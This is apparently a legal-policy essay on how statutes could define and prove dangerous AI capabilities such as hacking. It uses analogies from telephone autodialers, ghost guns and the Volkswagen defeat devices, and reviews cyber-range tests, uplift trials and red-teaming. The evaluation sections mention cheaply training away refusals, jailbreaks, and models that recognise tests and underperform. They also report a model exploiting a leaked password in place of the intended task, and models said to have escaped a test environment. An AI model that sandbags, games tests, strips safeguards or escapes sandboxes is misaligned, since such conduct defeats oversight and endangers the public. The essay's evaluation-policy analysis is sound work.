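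A model may also need a scaffold or a skilled user. Model M only produces text, so it can't access a hospital's server unless another program runs its commands. With a scaffold that shows it the results and lets it try again, it might breach a network that it could never breach in a single reply. A professional hacker might breach the network with only a few lines of code from Model M, but that would be little evidence of how much the model helps beginners. If the professional then publishes a scaffold that anyone can run, beginners no longer need the professional's skill. A law about help for non-experts should therefore count scaffolds that non-experts can get.

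### "Could be easily modified"

Biden's order addressed two of these conditions. Its definition in the Federal Register (2023) covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous skills, and it applied even to models with safeguards. Adding a filter therefore didn't exempt a model, and neither did training it to refuse dangerous requests, if others could easily reverse that training.

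The order did not specify for whom the modification had to be easy. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, its engineers might remove the refusals in an afternoon, while nobody outside the company could remove them at all. The order is no longer in force, but Sanders and Casar used nearly the same wording in their September summary, which adds prison sentences. The summary would also have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Under the sponsors' definition, removing a capability would be enough only if nobody could easily restore it.

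Under President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether their models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Leaving the decision to an official can work in a voluntary scheme, but a ban needs a standard that developers can apply themselves.

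### What a telephone has the capacity to do

American courts spent years on a similar question about telephones. A 1991 law generally forbids using an autodialer to call or text mobile phones without the recipient's consent. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Violators owe at least $500 in damages for each violation.

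In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission decided that a device's capacity included features that someone could add with new software. Judge Srinivasan, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2018). Under the Commission's reading, every smartphone would have been an autodialer, because anyone can download an app that dials random numbers. Texting a party invitation to a new acquaintance whose number came from a mutual friend would have broken federal law.

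Srinivasan thought it more useful to ask how much it takes to turn a device into an autodialer, from flipping a switch to rebuilding it completely. The court found the labels "present" and "potential" less helpful, since even a phone with an autodialer button doesn't work as an autodialer until someone presses the button. The Commission had accepted that a purely theoretical possibility wasn't enough, but its only example was converting a rotary-dial phone, which left it unclear how the rule applied to equipment newer than a rotary phone but less adaptable than a smartphone.

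A few months later, in *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc* (2018), a case about 153 calls to one woman's phone, the appeals court in New York threw out a ruling that had relied on the Commission's reading. The court counted only functions a device could perform without further modification, whether or not the caller used them.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in a different way in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept getting texts about logins to a Facebook account, although he didn't have one. The Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers, and Duguid hadn't claimed that Facebook's system did so. The Court noted that his reading would have covered virtually all modern mobile phones. It narrowed the function an autodialer must be able to perform, but didn't settle how much new software a system could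 need and still have the "capacity" to perform it. As with bump stocks, the narrower reading left companies free to use other mechanisms. For example, a system that automatically dials thousands of people from a stored list usually falls outside the definition.

Drafters of AI laws can also narrow the task. "Finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws" covers far fewer models than "helping with cyberattacks", even if the law allows for some modification. Or they can limit the consequences of meeting the definition. The Commission had treated every call from a device with the capacity as an autodialer call, even one dialled by hand. A dissenting commissioner would have covered only calls that used the autodialer functions, and under that reading a broad definition would have done little damage. Similarly, an overbroad definition of a model's capabilities is much less serious if it requires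 someone to file a report than if it sends them to prison.

### What counts as "readily"

The Gun Control Act of 1968 explicitly covers potential firearms as well as working ones, since it applies to any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile with an explosive. Companies nevertheless sold kits of gun parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that kits weren't firearms. Law-enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF, the federal firearms agency, adopted a rule that covered kits a buyer could readily complete.

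In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Gun Control Act covers some gun kits, rejecting the argument of several manufacturers and hobbyists that it covers none. Justice Gorsuch, quoted in the ABA Journal, described a test in which a novice built a pistol from one company's kit in 21 minutes, with common tools and instructions from YouTube. The Act names starter guns, which fire blanks, as weapons, and the Court found that finishing the kit took no more time, expertise or specialised equipment than converting a starter gun. The Court left kits that are harder to finish for later cases, because some may need so much work that they aren't yet weapons.

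ATF's rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* lists factors including expertise, equipment, missing parts, feasibility and expense. In the proposed version, which Small Arms Review reprinted, no single factor was decisive. Some judges have accepted far more than 21 minutes. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court accepted about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. The wording is loose, but according to the ATF rule, courts have repeatedly rejected claims that "readily" is too vague.

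An older ATF ruling offers an even closer analogy to model safeguards. It classified the KG-9, a semi-automatic pistol, as "designed" to fire automatically, a category that includes guns whose design allows automatic fire once someone simply modifies or removes a part. Training away a model's refusals is a bit like removing such a part.

### A test for models

An AI law could define "easily modified" by how much money, working time, expertise and data the change takes. Testers should check that the model still works afterwards, because crude retraining can ruin it. They should also make the same change to a comparison model that lacks the skill being tested, such as hacking. If both models end up equally good at it, the skill probably came from the new data.

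Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator sets 100 practice attacks and treats 50 successes as substantial. It calls a change to a model easy if the change costs less than $10,000, takes less than a week, uses public data and needs no specialist. Testers then try several changes on Model M and on Model N, a comparison model of similar size.

| Change | Cost | Hours of work | Expertise | Data | Model M | Model N |
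|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | None | None | 4 | 3 |
| Train away refusals | $300 | 6 | Able to follow an online guide | 200 public examples | 46 | 9 |
| Train away refusals and add a free scaffold | $500 | 10 | Able to follow an online guide | 200 public examples | 63 | 14 |
| Train on attack programs and add the scaffold | $3 million | 6,000 | Specialist team | 80,000 private examples | 88 | 81 |

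As sold, Model M solves almost nothing. After $500 and ten hours of work, it solves 63 tasks, while the same work barely improves Model N. The regulator can fairly say that Model M already had most of the skill. The $3 million project is much weaker evidence of this, because it makes the two models almost equally good.

The limits are arbitrary, and the difficulty of modifying a model will change over time. If somebody publishes a better guide, a model that was hard to modify at its release may become easy to modify a year later, without any action by its developer. But the developer would at least know what to measure. The developer and the regulator are bound to disagree about how hard testers must look for the easiest modification, which is a question about evidence.

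Model M falls four tasks short of the threshold when its refusals are removed but no scaffold is added. The regulator's case therefore depends on whether adding a scaffold counts as modifying the model.

### Where the model ends

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed laws, standards and research papers and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. It proposes that a model is its trained weights and architecture, and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, training a model to stop refusing requests changes the model, while adding a scaffold changes only the system.

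The regulator would lose its case against Model M if the statute covered only models that someone could easily modify. Drafters can avoid this by also covering models that someone could easily build into a dangerous system. Otherwise the developer can correctly point out that its model lacks tools, and the scaffold's author that the scaffold lacks skill, even though the two together can break into a hospital's computers.

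The boundary also affects who gets the blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the parts they had added brought out the behaviour. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, argued in its defence that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of people's faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

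### Who answers for someone else's changes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has proposed a model bill for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would make the original developer of a defective model liable as its manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The alteration must have caused the harm, and the developer must have been unable to reasonably foresee it. Routine fine-tuning and prompts don't count as substantial alterations, nor does any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer has to prove that the exception applies.

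The developer of Model M would probably be held responsible for an attack that followed the $300 change, because AI companies know that people train away refusals. The developer would have a better defence if someone had spent $3 million training the model on private attack programs.

California's SB 1047 instead used the size of the change to decide whether a modified model counted as new. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, further training produced a new covered model only if it exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds. After smaller changes, the original developer kept its duties for the modified copies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

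The size of a change is a reasonable guide when small changes mainly release skills that a model already has. It works badly when someone adds a small amount of very unusual data, such as unpublished research on making a virus more contagious. Training a harmless model on the same data would help here. If that model became just as dangerous, the person who supplied the data should be responsible for the result.

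Releasing a model's weights openly makes the original developer's position much harder. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, repair a filter quickly or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. For such a model, "easily modified" covers changes that anyone could easily make for as long as copies exist.

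The Future of Life Institute bill would count a developer as a manufacturer if it released the weights behind a harmful deployment. This is harsh on a company whose release also let universities study the model and hospitals run it without sending patient records elsewhere. But the company could have tested how easily people could modify the model before choosing a release it couldn't undo.

### Should safeguards count?

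Biden's order disregarded safeguards. The EU's ban on intimate images, by contrast, makes inadequate safeguards part of the case against a supplier of a general-purpose tool. The Future of Life Institute takes a middle course. Safeguards don't affect whether the bill covers a model, but they help a court decide whether the model is defective.

The case for disregarding a model's filters is that they fail and that they restrain only some people. Users find jailbreaks that get past them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, and the developer's own staff may work without them too. A developer can also change a filter overnight, so the same weights could be covered by the law one week and not the next. The regulator would have to prove that each new filter was inadequate.

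On the other hand, customers use the whole system, and a capability that none of them can reach doesn't harm them. Developers also have less reason to pay for good safeguards if those safeguards don't count under the law. A ban that applied regardless of safeguards could cover most of the leading models, including those that hospitals use to find their own security flaws, much as the Commission's reading covered every smartphone.

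Much of this disagreement goes away if the answer depends on the duty. A duty to protect weights from theft should disregard filters, because a thief won't use them. A ban on offering dangerous capabilities to the public should consider safeguards, because it concerns what the public can get. Model M's developer could then lawfully sell access through its own servers, with good filters, but would still have to guard the weights. If it offered the weights for download, only safeguards that could withstand $300 and six hours of work would count.

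## What tests of a model's behaviour can prove

A regulator may need only one well-documented success, under the conditions the law permits, to prove that Model M can break into a hospital's network. It is harder for the developer to prove that the model can't, because a better prompt, a different scaffold or one more attempt might have worked.

British government tests of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate what a model's successes and failures can prove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, in three of its ten attempts. No model had completed it before. The model never completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses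 on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily make the model bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT.

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. This checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. If a developer had told a court in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, that would have been true only of the earlier version. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that two versions of very different strength went by the name Mythos Preview, and that the organisations in the restricted release got the stronger one.

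If the law sets a success rate, a few successes may not be enough to prove that a model meets it. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). If a law covered only models that succeed at least half the time, neither result would settle whether the model was covered.

### What sixty failures leave open

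Suppose testers set Model M against a practice hospital network 60 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 60 failures are compatible with Model M succeeding in almost 5% of its attempts, which is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, a gang that made 100 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

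Dividing three by the number of failures gives a quick estimate of the bound.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Three thousand attempts are feasible for a short test, but hardly for The Last Ones, where AISI let a single attempt use up to 100 million tokens.

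The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If Model M fails because it can't get past one particular firewall, it will probably fail the next hundred times for the same reason, and the gang's chances are much worse than the table shows. But 60 attempts on one network are little evidence of how the model would do on other networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested statistical models that address this second problem, using 22 language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate how well a language model would do on the wider class of questions that a test's questions are drawn from.

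The distinction matters for Model M, which solved 46 of the regulator's 100 practice attacks after its refusals were removed, four short of the threshold. If those 100 attacks are a random sample of the attacks the law covers, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is about 36% to 56%, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

An upper bound also applies only to the conditions the testers tried. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model's best performance, can make a capable model look harmless. In one set of tests, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold to compare results over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

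Testers can miss an ability by giving up too soon. When the security company Irregular tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often stopped early or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. Irregular told it to carry on, but a less patient tester would have recorded a failure. Models may also recognise tests or perform below their ability in them, so a poor score can understate what a model can do.

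Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, produced both kinds of evidence in tests by the American and British governments. Tabbit's *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026), a summary on a software company's website, reports that the model failed in all 41 browser tasks to reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. Those failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 7% on similar tasks. The model also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which shows that it can take over at least one undefended network.

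### Questions and practice tasks

Exam questions are the quickest test to run but the least realistic. A tester can ask a model thousands of them in an afternoon and compare its score with those of human experts, but the format can change the result. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models o1 and o3 had both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to pick one right answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the single-answer format may have been too easy to reveal the difference.

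The choice of questions can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports several biology tests of that model and its predecessors. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert's 22.1% on 350 virology questions. Lawyers on either side of a case could cite one of these results in support.

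A model may also have seen the questions and answers in training, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Some testers therefore keep questions secret. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine benchmarks to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and had reason to consider two of them uncontaminated. According to Defense One (2026), NIST has also started a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, beginning with image analysis. Secrecy makes a score more trustworthy but harder for a defendant to challenge.

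In a task benchmark, the model has to do the work instead of answering questions about it. The standard exercise in computer security is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges require a chain of such steps.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a cyber range with 15 scenarios. The model had 16 attempts at each scenario and passed if it succeeded once. It passed 12 scenarios, or 80%, but its success rate per attempt could be much lower. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would have a 56% chance of passing a scenario. OpenAI's measure is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. In a separate test on flaws in web applications, OpenAI measured the success rate of single attempts, which was 90%.

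OpenAI regards good results on its three cyber benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to reach the threshold on all three. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. This is a sensible policy for a company deciding how careful to be, but a regulator who has to prove that a model is dangerous must do more than show that nobody has ruled it out.

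OpenAI is cautious partly because cyber ranges differ from real attacks. UK AISI's ranges have no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems after someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Low scores can go out of date quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whether a model can plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this test at the end of 2025. The leading closed models began solving parts of it a few months later, and Kimi K3 has since done the same.

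High scores cause a different problem, because a test that is too easy can't separate the best models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. If a law covered every model at least as good as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5's developer could dispute whether this result proved that the law covered its model. Harder tests can separate models for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

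### Letting experts try

In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous. They can follow up a promising answer, change their approach and combine tools, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Vanschoren (2025) considers red-teaming indispensable because fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen kinds of harm and expert adversaries may get round them.

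Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested how 18 models respond to harmful requests, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks in several wordings and simulated situations. The models' safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when based on the worst response to each item instead of the average. These scores mostly concern propensity, but a tester looking for a capability can also miss it by trying only one wording.

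Red-teaming is good at proving that a capability exists, since one success is enough, but much worse at showing who could use it. For tests about weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming alone can't establish whether a model systematically helps a population of non-experts more than the tools they already have. Testers need a comparison group to establish that.

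### Trials with people

An uplift trial uses a design taken from medicine. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group access to the AI, and compare the results. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in talent or motivation between the groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody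 taught them how to do the tasks, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to prove that AI doesn't help. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

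Other results from the trial favoured the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

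AI can help novices far more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. But ten people answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

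*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares these two studies, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This does little to help Model M's developer, because hacking is digital work. A lawyer who cited the laboratory trial in a computer-security case would be applying its results beyond the laboratory work it tested.

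In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, presumably partly because the novices sometimes overruled good answers. A trial can therefore understate how much a model would help someone who simply follows its advice. It can also overstate the danger, since volunteers don't have to acquire materials in secret or worry about the police.

In a trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had a model from the start, one never had it, and one used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Specialists marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. They rated instructions in some of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological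 weapons. A model can evidently give expert-level advice without giving people a measurable advantage, perhaps because they could find the advice elsewhere or couldn't use it. The participants only wrote plans, so the study can't show whether any of them would have worked.

### More help than what?

The choice of comparison can decide the result of an uplift trial. Most trials compare a model with an internet search. In a small trial, the AI company Reflection instead tested whether its model Beam would help novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection says the result was not statistically significant, and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory.

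Kimi K3 is a reasonable comparison for Reflection, which wanted to know how much danger its release would add. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so withholding an equally capable model might protect nobody. But if the law lets every developer compare its model with the most dangerous one already available, no single release adds much danger, even if the releases together add a great deal. Only the first developer to release such a dangerous model would break the law.

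The choice of comparison could greatly affect a case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trial of Model M splits 300 non-experts into three groups of 100. Within a week, 12 people with a search engine break into a practice hospital network, as do 27 with a free rival model and 30 with Model M. Model M helps an extra 18 people per hundred compared with the search engine (95% interval about 7 to 29), and an extra three compared with the rival (95% interval about −10 to 16). The regulator would present the first comparison and the developer the second, and both would be accurate. A statute that requires "substantial" help should specify which comparison counts.

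The definition of a non-expert also matters. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Gupta and colleagues required some college-level education in most of the relevant fields, but excluded people who had completed a degree in them. Zhang and colleagues relied on what participants said about their backgrounds, and some of their participants had experience testing language models.

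For hacking, a regulator may be able to prove part of the case without volunteers. If Model M can complete an attack alone, the user needs no skill at the attack itself. The regulator would still have to show that an ordinary person could install the scaffold, give it access to the target and get past the safeguards, but testers could check that with a much smaller and cheaper trial. AISI's ranges, however, start after someone has gained access to the network, so even a perfect score on one doesn't show how a beginner would get that access.

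### Incidents in the world

Incidents outside of tests are the most realistic evidence because they involve actual defences, mistakes and damage. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If investigators confirm such an attack from the records, the developer can't dismiss it as an artificial exercise.

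But a real incident lacks the controls of a test designed to answer a legal question. If a gang uses Model M to break into a hospital, investigators may not know which version the gang used, how many attempts it made, or how much its own members contributed. They also have no comparison group to show whether the gang would have got in without the model.

The absence of incidents is even harder to interpret. Model M may be incapable of an attack, its safeguards may be stopping people, or its users may all be honest. It may also have helped with attacks that nobody has traced to it. A year without known misuse is therefore some evidence about risk, but very little about capability.

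### A report that an opposing expert can check

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, defines validity as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A valid test of Model M would resemble what a non-expert would do to a hospital. If the test were also reproducible, a second tester would get much the same result. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for ensuring validity or reproducibility are "only beginning to emerge".

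The most detailed proposal for reporting such tests is a checklist of 28 items by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons, though most of it would suit a test of hacking. If the regulator wants the developer's expert to be able to check its case against Model M, its report should record at least

- the ability it is testing, and how that relates to the words of the statute;
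- the exact version of the weights, any changes to them, and which safeguards were on;
- the scaffold, tools, instructions, time and computing budget, and any human help;
- the tasks, who chose them, and whether the model could have seen them in training;
- the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, with complete logs;
- what counts as a success, who or what did the marking, and how refusals count;
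- the comparison group, how the testers recruited it, and what tools it had;
- the margin of error; and
- the result that would have led the regulator to drop the allegation, fixed before the test.

How a test scores refusals can by itself change the conclusion. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero in one of their tests, which makes sense for measuring what users actually get. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 fully or partly refused 30% of the questions and so appeared weaker than similar models.

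Even careful developers leave a lot out of their reports. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from the spring of 2025 against the STREAM checklist, choosing those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of which results would have proved its conclusions wrong. The companies wrote these reports before the checklist existed, so they can't be faulted for not following it, but an opposing expert would have had trouble checking any of them.

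Detailed test reports are useful because experts can find inconsistencies and flawed tests in them. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a table shows that GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario and the new model failed it, but the text attributes the earlier pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had also fixed an unintended flaw in the scenario that it found while working on GPT-5.2-Codex, so the newer model may have faced a harder test. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password that the designers had accidentally left in a system log, and used it instead of solving the intended puzzle. The developer's expert would call this test faulty, while the regulator's would reply that real attackers also use passwords exposed by mistake.

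Some of the information an expert needs would also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. This may reassure the public, but it doesn't let the developer's own expert rerun the attacks on Model M or look for an exposed password in the practice network.

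## Proving what a system does without knowing how

Even a thorough test report records only what Model M did. Neither the developer nor the regulator can explain how the weights produced the result. The developer might argue that a regulator who can't say how the model breaks into a network hasn't proved that the model caused the break-in.

Whether a regulator must show how a model works depends first on the statute. The law in *Cargill* described how a trigger works, so the judges had to study the trigger's mechanism. A ban on models "that can give non-experts substantial help in attacking computer systems" describes only a function, which people can observe. Courts often accept careful observation of things that nobody fully understands. On that reasoning, the regulator can prove its whole case without examining the model's internal workings.

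Medicine is the best-known precedent. American law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, but it doesn't require the maker to show how. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. If nobody knows a drug's mechanism, the labelling rules require the maker to state that on the label.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view of sniffer dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held unanimously that good results in controlled tests can be reason enough to trust a dog's alert, unless the defendant casts doubt on them. Florida's supreme court had wanted records of the dog's work in the field. The justices thought controlled tests were more informative, because when a dog alerts at a car and police find no drugs, nobody knows whether the dog made a mistake or smelled drugs that had been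 there earlier. Like an AI system, a dog learns from training, and its trainer can't inspect what happens in its brain. But the case was only about whether police had grounds for a search, which takes much less proof than a conviction.

### The Volkswagen case

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, quotes the American definition of a "defeat device", which is a device that makes a car's emission controls less effective in conditions that can reasonably be expected in normal use. The definition has exceptions, such as starting the engine or protecting the vehicle from damage.

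The EU's definition, set out in *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston delivered on 30 April 2020*, is more specific about how the device works. It covers any "element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter for the purpose of changing how the emission controls operate, and so makes them less effective in normal use. An authority therefore has to prove a mechanism, a purpose and an effect, but a tailpipe measurement directly proves only the effect.

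Engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they drove them along five routes in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit, but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. In the official test cycle at a California laboratory, however, the first two cars emitted only 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. The university confirmed that both were Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

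The engineers had ruled out some innocent explanations. They scanned the cars for faults beforehand and found none. They also drove with warm engines, whereas the official cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. But they did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit but met it when cruising on flat highway, so the company could have argued that hills caused the excess.

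For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for the high emissions its diesels produced in road tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts those emissions at up to 40 times the standard. American regulators then said they wouldn't approve the next year's diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices after the agencies demanded one, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The road tests had therefore proved the excess emissions before regulators learned from Volkswagen what caused them.

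Outside researchers (Contag and colleagues) later recovered the logic from the engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When the engine started, a function innocuously named "acoustic condition" checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The function then tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment and compared this with up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched official test cycles. As long as the journey stayed between at least one pair, the car kept its emissions low. Once the journey had left all of them, the software switched to its ordinary, dirtier settings. The researchers wrote a program to search for this logic and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software images.

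They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. It made the car clean its nitrogen-oxide trap less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. The European test lasted just under 20 minutes.

### The European ruling

French investigators had much less help in making their case against a manufacturer that the court papers call Company X. The company refused to answer the investigating judges' questions or to tell them how it calibrated its engines. The chairman of its French subsidiary had acknowledged that the software was in about 950,000 cars, but denied that the software was deceptive.

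The investigators relied on tests. According to Sharpston, some of the company's cars emitted up to 3.6 times as much nitrogen oxide as when they were approved. In further tests on three cars, a valve that recirculates exhaust gas opened much wider during the approval cycle. A court-appointed expert concluded from these results that the cars contained something that detected the cycle. The expert estimated that the cars would have produced about half as much nitrogen oxide if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the test.

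In case C-693/18, the French court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such software would be a defeat device. The Court of Justice said yes, according to its press release, *Un constructeur ne peut installer un dispositif d'invalidation* (2020). Software counts as an element of design if it acts on the emission controls and makes them less effective. It remains a defeat device even if someone occasionally drives the way the test does and gets the cleaner settings on the road. The company couldn't justify the software on the grounds that it slowed the engine's ageing, because only an immediate risk of damage that makes driving dangerous can justify it.

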